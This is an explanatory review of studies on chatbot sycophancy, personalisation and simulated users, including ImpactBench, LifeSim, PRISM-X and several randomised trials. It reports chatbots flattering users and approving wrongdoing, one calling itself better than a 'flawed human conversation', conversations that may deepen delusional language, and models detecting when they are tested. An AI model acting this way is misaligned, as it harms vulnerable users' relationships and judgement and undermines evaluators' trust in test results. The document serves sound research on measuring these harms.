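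A chatbot can pass a test that stops after its first answer but fail when a simulated user presses it further. In one transcript, a simulated user complained to Gemini 3.7 Flash that her sister had responded to her stress about work with unwanted advice. When she asked whether the chatbot understood her better than her sister did, it distinguished its replies from human understanding. After she pressed the point, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

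Ten experts from the project rated the realism of the simulated user in 86 conversations. The average rating was 3.07 out of 4, and they considered 81% of the conversations somewhat or very realistic. They judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of the conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore describe the conversations as stress tests and warn against treating the failure rates as estimates for ordinary use.

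ImpactBench compares chatbots with each other and teenage users with adult ones, but it doesn't test personalisation or prolonged use. It doesn't compare the same chatbot with and without information about the user, and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. It could be extended, since the form for proposing new tests already includes a question about what the chatbot has learned about the user from earlier conversations.

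### Imitating Reddit users for 34 turns

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) ran longer conversations to test whether chatbots make delusional ideas worse. The term informally describes cases in which someone's delusions seem to begin or grow during heavy chatbot use.

The researchers started with 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. They compared them with people from forums on subjects such as cooking and physics who had not posted in the mental-health forums. They used propensity scores, as Yuan and colleagues did for Replika users, to match the two groups on how much people posted and how they wrote.

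GPT-5-nano then imitated each person, using five of their old posts as examples, and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a small version of Llama or Qwen. A classifier gave the simulated user's messages a DelusionScore, the estimated probability that a text belongs with the posts about delusion-like experiences.

| Chatbot | Change per turn, delusion-related history | Change per turn, comparison users |
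|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.014 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.012 |

The direction is consistent, but the size of the change is harder to believe. The average score with GPT-5 was 0.75, and the score can't exceed 1. A straight line with that average and a slope of 0.021 would reach about 1.1 by turn 34, so either the rise flattened out or the slope doesn't describe the whole conversation.

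It's also unclear how much of the rise came from the chatbot. A model that has to keep writing in the style of a frightened person may become more extreme whatever replies it gets. To check, the researchers could have had each simulated user talk to a partner that gave only bland, fixed answers. The matched comparison users don't solve this, because a model imitating someone who posts about cooking has no delusional theme to build on. Some of the comparison conversations also came from existing collections of chats between people and AI, so the groups differed in more than their posting history.

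Better evidence comes from a version of the experiment that changed only the chatbot. Before each reply, the researchers gave the chatbot the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and told it to respond "accordingly". With the same kind of simulated user, scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn. The chatbot's replies therefore affect how these conversations develop.

This version is personalised in a narrow sense, because the chatbot adapted to information about the user, and that information seems to have been protective. But any mention of a "delusion score" is also a cue to be careful. Giving every simulated user the same meaningless score would show whether the chatbot used the information or only responded to the cue. The rest of the study tests long conversations rather than personalisation, because the chatbots had no stored notes and each simulated user had only one conversation.

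A user's score can fall without the user becoming healthier. If the chatbot changes the subject from a plot by forum moderators to how moderation works, the user's language will look less delusional simply because the topic changed. Shimgekar and colleagues say that they measured language, not belief. They also used language to check the simulated users, whose posts resembled those of the person they imitated more than those of a random person, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 compared with 0.61 to 0.70. This similarity doesn't show that the model would react to a chatbot as that person would.

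### A simulated life

In both of these systems, the simulated user has no life outside the conversation. *LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) tries to simulate that life too. Each user has a profile covering age, education, personality and lasting preferences. Using records of real people's movements around cities, a language model invents events that suit the time, place, weather and person. Each event gives the user a reason to ask the chatbot for help.

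Before writing a message, the simulator checks whether the chatbot is repeating itself, which counts against the chatbot. It then infers an emotion and decides whether to continue the conversation. When the researchers removed the steps for memory or emotion, an LLM judge rated the messages as less consistent with the user's profile.

The benchmark has 120 users with ten events each, or 1,200 scenarios. It tests whether chatbots meet both the needs users state and those they leave unsaid. For example, a woman who asks where to have lunch may not mention that she is vegetarian. GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 on stated needs and 48.9 on unstated ones. In a separate test with histories of up to ten events, chatbots met unstated needs less well as the history grew longer.

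In one experiment, LifeSim does compare chatbots with and without a form of personalisation, a summary of the user's preferences that the chatbot updates after each event. The summary helped overall, but some models got steadily better at identifying preferences while others stayed level or got slightly worse. Duan and colleagues conclude that such a simple memory has limited benefits.

LifeSim, however, measures how well the chatbot knows the user, not whether it uses that knowledge to help her or to flatter her. The simulated users' preferences are also stable by design, and the researchers generated the events before the tested chatbots took part. If the woman with the difficult sister were a simulated user in LifeSim, whether she went to the party would be fixed in advance, whatever the chatbot advised.

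| | ImpactBench | Reddit-based simulation | LifeSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 6 turns | 34 turns | Up to 10 events |
| Personalisation on and off | No | Only by supplying the DelusionScore | Yes, with a summary of preferences |
| Outcome | The chatbot's behaviour | The simulated user's language | Needs met and preferences identified |
| Can the chatbot change the user? | Within one conversation | Within one conversation | Not in any lasting way |

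None of these systems runs all six steps. A study of lasting harm would need LifeSim's memory and repeated events, a simulated user whom the chatbot can change, and evidence that this user changes as a real person would.

### Comparing simulated people with the originals

*PRISM-X* provides the most direct check on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate their human participants, giving it each person's demographic details and what that person had written about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The simulated participants then took part in the same experiment, with the same four models (individually tuned, pooled, base and prompted).

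The twins ranked the four models under two conditions. In the easier one, a twin first read the four conversations that the human participant had held. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the models, with the same general instructions about what to discuss.

Averaged over all users, the twins' preferences closely matched people's. Kirk and colleagues estimated how popular each model was with people and with twins, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when the twins read the human conversations and 0.98 when they had their own conversations. But each correlation is based on only four models, so getting the clear winners and losers right is enough to make it high. The twins that read human conversations ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, the reverse of people's ranking. The gap between those two models was small, but only that comparison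 isolates the effect of tailoring a model to one person.

To compare individual rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

Suppose a woman ranks the four models in the order individually tuned, pooled, base, prompted, and her simulated twin ranks them in the order pooled, individually tuned, prompted, base. They disagree about the order of the top two and the bottom two, but agree about the other four pairs, so tau is $(4 - 2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and random guessing gives 0 on average.

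If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, which makes the results easier to read:

| Compared with the person's ranking | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Twin after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
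| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row is included because people's rankings and ratings of the same models often implied different orders, and no simulator could be expected to match people better than they match themselves. People gave both answers in the same sitting, though, so they might agree less with themselves a week later, which would make the twins look slightly better by comparison.

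Even so, the twins that held their own conversations captured little about individuals. Going by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, people ranked the individually tuned model first in about a third of trials. Always guessing that this model was the favourite, with no information about the participant, would have been right about as often as these twins were.

The overall ranking of models can be right even when the rankings for individual users are poor. If one user's simulated twin wrongly predicts a preference for the base model and another's wrongly predicts the opposite, the errors cancel in the average. This is less of a problem for a company choosing one model for everybody than for someone studying personalisation, who needs to know whether a reply suits a particular user.

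The twins differed from people in other ways:

- They were much more swayed by a model's position on the screen. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the positions, so this didn't favour any model overall, but it would have added noise to individual rankings and may account for some of the low agreement.
- They chose different topics and were far more alike than real participants. A personalised chatbot may do most harm to people with unusual lives, and a uniform set of twins will include few of them.
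- Their conversations developed differently over several turns. This could matter more in a long simulation, because each session depends on the ones before it.

Twins and people were about equally likely to reward sycophancy. They differed over relationship-seeking. For people, each extra point on a ten-point scale of this trait multiplied the odds of ranking a model first by 1.12. For twins that held their own conversations, the figure was about

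$$1.12 \times 0.86 \approx 0.96$$

so friendliness of this kind made no difference to them or slightly put them off. A simulation with users like these could underestimate how attached people become to a warm chatbot.

### Easier to talk to than real people

GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and *PRISM-X* tested only one way of instructing it. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulators with real users. They collected about 1,000 real conversations in which someone worked on a single task, such as planning a trip or writing a job application, for at least four turns. Each simulator then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

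The researchers compared whole collections of conversations rather than judging whether each one looked realistic. This is a stricter test than the expert ratings in ImpactBench, because it can detect simulated users who are believable individually but unrealistic as a group, such as a thousand users who are all cheerful, articulate and explain everything.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Simulators based on ordinary chatbots wrote between 309 and 2,102, generally with fewer mistakes. They also gave the assistant much more positive feedback and more personal details. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are, because real users are vaguer and harder to please.

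For research on personalisation, the extra disclosure is the most worrying difference. A simulated user who volunteers details about her job, illnesses and quarrels gives the chatbot far more to remember than most people would. Studies could then overestimate the effect of memory on the replies, whether good or bad.

Simulators disclosed personal information less realistically when given a more detailed persona. Liu and colleagues measured how far each simulator's pattern of personal disclosures was from that of real users, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The distance was 50 to 58 when the instructions described only "a human user", and 78 to 92 when they described someone who suited the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. The simulator probably treats every detail in its instructions as something to mention, whereas a real person with diabetes may ask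 ten questions about food without saying why.

Adding typing errors to simulated users' messages may not change much. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared conversations with and without these edits and found that the chatbots' failure rate changed by −1.2 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to 1.4).

### Training a model to be a user

Simulators based on ordinary chatbots are probably clearer, more patient and more helpful than real users, because developers train chatbots to be that way and the models keep those habits when they play the person asking for help. An alternative is to train a model on what real users write.

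One of the seven simulators, UserLM, works this way. Its developers trained it to produce the user's side of conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with chatbots. It came closest to real users on most of the measures:

| Distance from real users (0 = identical) | UserLM | Simulators based on ordinary chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What users ask for | 9.9 | 14.7 to 29.6 |
| Feedback to the assistant | 6.7 | 25.4 to 45.4 |
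| Personal disclosures | 22.7 | 49.6 to 91.5 |

This comparison is somewhat generous to UserLM, because Liu and colleagues drew some of their real conversations from WildChat, which UserLM was trained on. A fair test would use conversations from a source UserLM had never seen. Liu and colleagues also followed the UserLM developers' advice to reject any generated message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, so the messages were realistic in length partly because of this filter rather than UserLM's training.

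UserLM still differed from real users. It wrote too little, about 90 words per conversation, and used a much narrower vocabulary. It was worse than GPT-4o-mini at matching how many turns people take. When it asked for help with a job application, it left out the clients and colleagues that real applicants mention. Real users expressed sadness much more often when writing songs and poems than when looking for music, but UserLM did not reproduce this difference. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may need different simulators for different uses.

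A simulator for studying attachment or loneliness would need to be validated separately, because the 1,000 conversations were about tasks. Although 62 of them concerned mental health, none shows how a person behaves with a chatbot she has confided in for months. UserLM was also trained to predict what a user writes next in a conversation, not what happens to her between conversations.

### Questions about the chatbot and questions about the person

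Simulation works best for studying the chatbot's behaviour. It can show whether a chatbot keeps its position when a user pushes back five times, and which of two chatbots gives way sooner. If the chatbot's memory carries over between sessions, simulation could also show whether a user's one angry remark about a sister still affects its replies twenty sessions later. These tests need the simulated user to write plausible messages, but not to change as a real person would.

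Even these answers depend on the chatbot responding to a simulated user as it would to a real one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and could not tell how much this affected their results. A simulated user who writes in polished paragraphs could make a test easier to detect.

Simulated users don't provide direct evidence of how a chatbot changes real people. If a simulated woman becomes lonelier after 200 sessions with a personalised chatbot, the result shows what one language model predicts for a lonely woman. The model may have learned to predict this from novels or from news stories about people who fell in love with chatbots. Running 10,000 copies would narrow the confidence interval without making the prediction more accurate.

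Researchers could test such a simulator against trials that have already finished. In the four-week trial, memory made people see the chatbot slightly more as a friend but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. A simulator that went through the same 20 conversations should reproduce both results without having seen them. If its simulated users became much more attached or much more depressed, researchers shouldn't trust its one-year forecast. If it passed, they would have some reason to believe its one-month predictions, but they would still need people who had used a personalised chatbot for a year to check its longer forecasts.

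## Whether a model's replies predict changes in its users

Researchers have tested whether a chatbot's excessive agreement harms people by giving them chatbots that flatter to different degrees and measuring how the users change.

### What sycophantic replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of a model's replies approved of the poster's actions. Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested whether such replies affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply about it. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past.

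The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes the instructions for that third experiment. One chatbot treated the participant's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about.

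These experiments compare approval with condemnation, so part of the 1.03 points may come from the condemning chatbot making people feel guilty. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured the "dependence" in the title only through ratings of trust and how likely people said they were to use the chatbot for similar questions, which was 0.61 points higher after the live conversation.

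*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. Its five preregistered studies had 3,075 participants, and all the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views. The neutral one drafted a reply without being told to take a side, and a second call to a language model then removed any leftover validation.

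In the first study, 228 people said they wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from someone close to them than from AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. They rated the sycophantic one higher for these two kinds of support (d = 0.54 and d = 0.73), but not for information or practical advice. In the third, 592 people said what they expected from a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26).

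The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice rather than AI | 0.37 points weaker | 0.19 |
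| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by AI | 0.13 points against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |

The two main differences were small but remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result is more tentative. The comparison doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use.

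In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral chatbot. This strengthens the suspicion that condemnation caused some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

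Both groups of researchers varied sycophancy, not personalisation. Their chatbots had no profile of the user, and Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation.

### Multiplying one result by the other

It is tempting to fill this gap with arithmetic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. If harm rises in proportion to agreement, then

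$$\text{harm from profile} = \text{extra agreement from profile} \times \frac{\text{harm from sycophantic chatbot}}{\text{extra agreement from sycophantic chatbot}}$$

The three-week trial supplies the harm, 0.19 points of social satisfaction. But nobody has published how often its two chatbots agreed inappropriately by the benchmark's rules. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the sycophantic one did so 70 percentage points more often. The profile would then reduce satisfaction by

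$$7 \times \frac{0.19}{70} = 0.019$$

points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that. If the chatbots differed by only 20 percentage points, the answer would be 0.067, more than three times as large.

Whatever number goes in, the calculation assumes that both studies measured sycophancy on the same scale. The benchmark counts only inappropriate agreement, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues told their chatbot to support the user's views in general, and checked the difference partly by asking participants how validating or challenging it had been. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire on which people rate a chatbot's sycophancy, could provide a common unit, but people may not recognise flattery directed at them. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants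 were about as likely to mention objectivity when describing the approving chatbot as the condemning one.

The cleanest solution is to test the same chatbots in both benchmarks and trials. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Its results cast doubt on a second assumption, that each extra unit of sycophancy has the same effect. On one benchmark, the version told to put accuracy first agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7% and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. These steps are nearly equal, but people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and satisfying than the ordinary one, while their ratings of the ordinary version and the sycophantic ones did not differ significantly.

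On another benchmark, accuracy when users pushed back ranged from 81.9% for the accuracy-first version to 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet the version people talked to had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions about topics such as a four-day working week. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the trials could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, and smaller effects may have gone unnoticed.

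*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which even the direction of the effect depended on which conditions were compared. The researchers had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

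The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot had a bias of 59 percentage points, and its users' choices did not differ detectably from those made with no chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people towards their first leanings, but the information in the ordinary chatbot's replies outweighed this effect. Comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot would therefore give the wrong sign for the harm per unit of sycophancy. Estimating that harm requires a comparison with an equally informative but less sycophantic chatbot.

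The calculation also assumes that personalisation affects people only by making a chatbot more agreeable. If $a$ is the extra agreement, $b$ is the harm per unit of agreement and $c$ is the effect through every other route, the total is

$$\text{total effect} = ab + c$$

and the calculation sets $c$ to zero. That seems unlikely. In the three-week trial, feeling understood by the AI accounted for an estimated 59% of the shift towards asking it for advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a detailed memory could produce the same feeling without overt flattery. The finding by Kelley and Riedl that profiles make replies more emotionally validating, even when they question the user's account, is consistent with this. But $c$ could also be a benefit, because a chatbot that knows someone's circumstances can give better advice. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found almost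 no effect of memory on average emotional health, which could mean that both terms are small or that they cancel out.

### Crossing personalisation with sycophancy

Flattery may also affect users differently when the chatbot remembers details about them. A user told "You handled that well" after a quarrel with their sister might find the praise more convincing, or more calculated, if the chatbot remembers the last three quarrels.

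A two-by-two trial would test this directly. Researchers would randomly assign people to a generic or personalised chatbot, and independently make that chatbot balanced or sycophantic. With $P = 1$ for personalised and $S = 1$ for sycophantic, the model is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + \beta_S S + \beta_{PS}(P \times S) + \varepsilon$$

$\beta_P$ is the effect of personalisation when the chatbot is balanced, and $\beta_S$ is the effect of sycophancy when it is generic. The interaction term is the difference between two effects of sycophancy:

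$$\beta_{PS} = (\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{10}) - (\bar{Y}_{01} - \bar{Y}_{00})$$

The first subscript is $P$ and the second is $S$. Suppose the trial measured social satisfaction and produced these invented averages:

| | Balanced | Sycophantic | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.7 | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Personalised | 5.7 | 5.2 | −0.5 |

Here $\beta_{PS}$ is $-0.5 - (-0.2) = -0.3$. Personalisation has no effect when the chatbot is balanced, but it more than doubles the harm from sycophancy. A multiplication based on experiments with generic chatbots would leave out this extra harm.

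Researchers would need to take care to keep the two features separate, because a profile can itself make a model more sycophantic. The "balanced" personalised chatbot might therefore flatter people more than the balanced generic one. Researchers could remove validating language from both chatbots' drafts, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their neutral version, and have one judge score all the transcripts. They could also add a fifth arm with a personalised chatbot whose drafts are left uncorrected. Comparing it with the balanced personalised chatbot would show how much harm comes from the sycophancy that personalisation causes, and comparing the two balanced chatbots would show the effect of personalisation through other routes.

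The trial would need about 780 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations for either feature. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 3,100 people, before allowing for dropout.

Some existing trials have part of this design. Cheng and colleagues crossed sycophancy with a warm or machine-like style in one experiment, and with whether participants thought the reply came from AI or a person in another. Neither feature significantly changed how much sycophancy affected people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends, although each experiment could easily have missed an interaction smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Sycophancy had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. A chatbot with a profile of the user might seem better informed or less impartial, so it is hard to predict from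 this whether the profile would strengthen or weaken the effect of sycophancy.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer, because it randomised memory and relationship-seeking independently, and the more relationship-seeking versions were also more sycophantic. Its data could give a rough estimate of the interaction, but couldn't separate the effects of sycophancy from those of relationship-seeking.

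### Users' approval as an outcome

Companies can easily collect users' ratings and often train models on them. People in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues rated the approving chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher in quality, although it had made them less willing to repair a relationship. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

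Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have found the opposite, since their participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The results are compatible if people dislike being challenged but also tire of constant praise. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added more flattery to a chatbot that already flattered users a lot. They suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. If so, user ratings won't give companies a reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

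Ratings also depend on what people wanted before they read a reply. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Participants rated the AI better than the stranger only if they had preferred AI. An LLM judge's ratings of how empathetic the AI's replies were did not differ between people who had preferred AI and people who hadn't. A benchmark that scores replies would therefore have missed the difference in how people experienced them.

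### When the chatbot changes the yardstick

After the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose to talk to next time. Of those who had talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human.

Based on the published group sizes, 67.7% of the people who talked to AI and 62.2% of those who talked to a stranger had wanted to talk to AI beforehand. Afterwards, the share choosing AI was 2.4 percentage points higher in the first group and 16.7 points lower in the second. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from conversations with strangers making people more willing to talk to strangers, rather than from conversations with AI making people prefer AI. It is hard to be sure without a group that had no conversation.

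The better evidence that AI changes preferences comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues reanalysed. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share who would discuss a personal issue with AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would discuss it with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Both shares barely changed among people assigned to non-personal topics. However, the non-personal group started at only 20.2% for AI, a larger gap than random assignment would normally produce between groups of about 330. Perhaps different sorts of people dropped out of each group, since the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled. The shift remained after adjustment for starting preferences.

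A change like this makes it hard to measure harm by asking people what they prefer. In another invented example, a woman rates an evening with a friend at 7 out of 10 and an evening with a chatbot at 4. After six months of using the chatbot, she rates the friend at 5 and the chatbot at 6, and she now spends her evenings with the chatbot. These evenings are 3 points worse than evenings with her friend by her old ratings, but 1 point better by her new ones. Recruiting more participants wouldn't settle which ratings to use.

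Satisfaction scores have a related problem, because people judge their experiences against what they expect. If $Q$ is how good someone's contact with friends is and $R$ is the standard she holds it to, her reported satisfaction is roughly

$$\text{satisfaction} = Q - R$$

A chatbot can lower a user's score for satisfaction with human contact by damaging her friendships or by raising her standards. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second explanation for their result, because participants became less satisfied with human contact without spending less time with people or feeling significantly less understood by them. If a chatbot lowered a user's standards instead, the harm would be easier to miss, because her score could stay the same while she lost contact with friends.

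Researchers can partly address this by recording facts that don't depend on a person's standards, like how often she sees friends or whether she made up with her sister. They can also have participants rate the same written description of an evening with a friend before and after the trial. Since the description stays the same, a fall in the ratings probably means that the participants' standards have changed.

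Researchers should still consider what users think after their preferences have changed. People often change their preferences because they have learned something. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants who talked to AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected, and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. A shy man who finds he can tell a chatbot things he has never told anyone may have good reason to prefer it. Researchers who count every move away from human company as harm are relying on their own view of how people should live.

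A user's opinion of a chatbot should carry more weight if he has tried the alternatives, knows that the chatbot tends to agree with him, and still prefers it after some time without it. The 54.6% of participants who chose the sycophantic chatbot don't meet that standard, because they had exchanged only three turns with each chatbot and didn't know which one was designed to flatter them. Researchers could tell them which one it was, show them the results on social satisfaction, and ask them to choose again a few weeks later.
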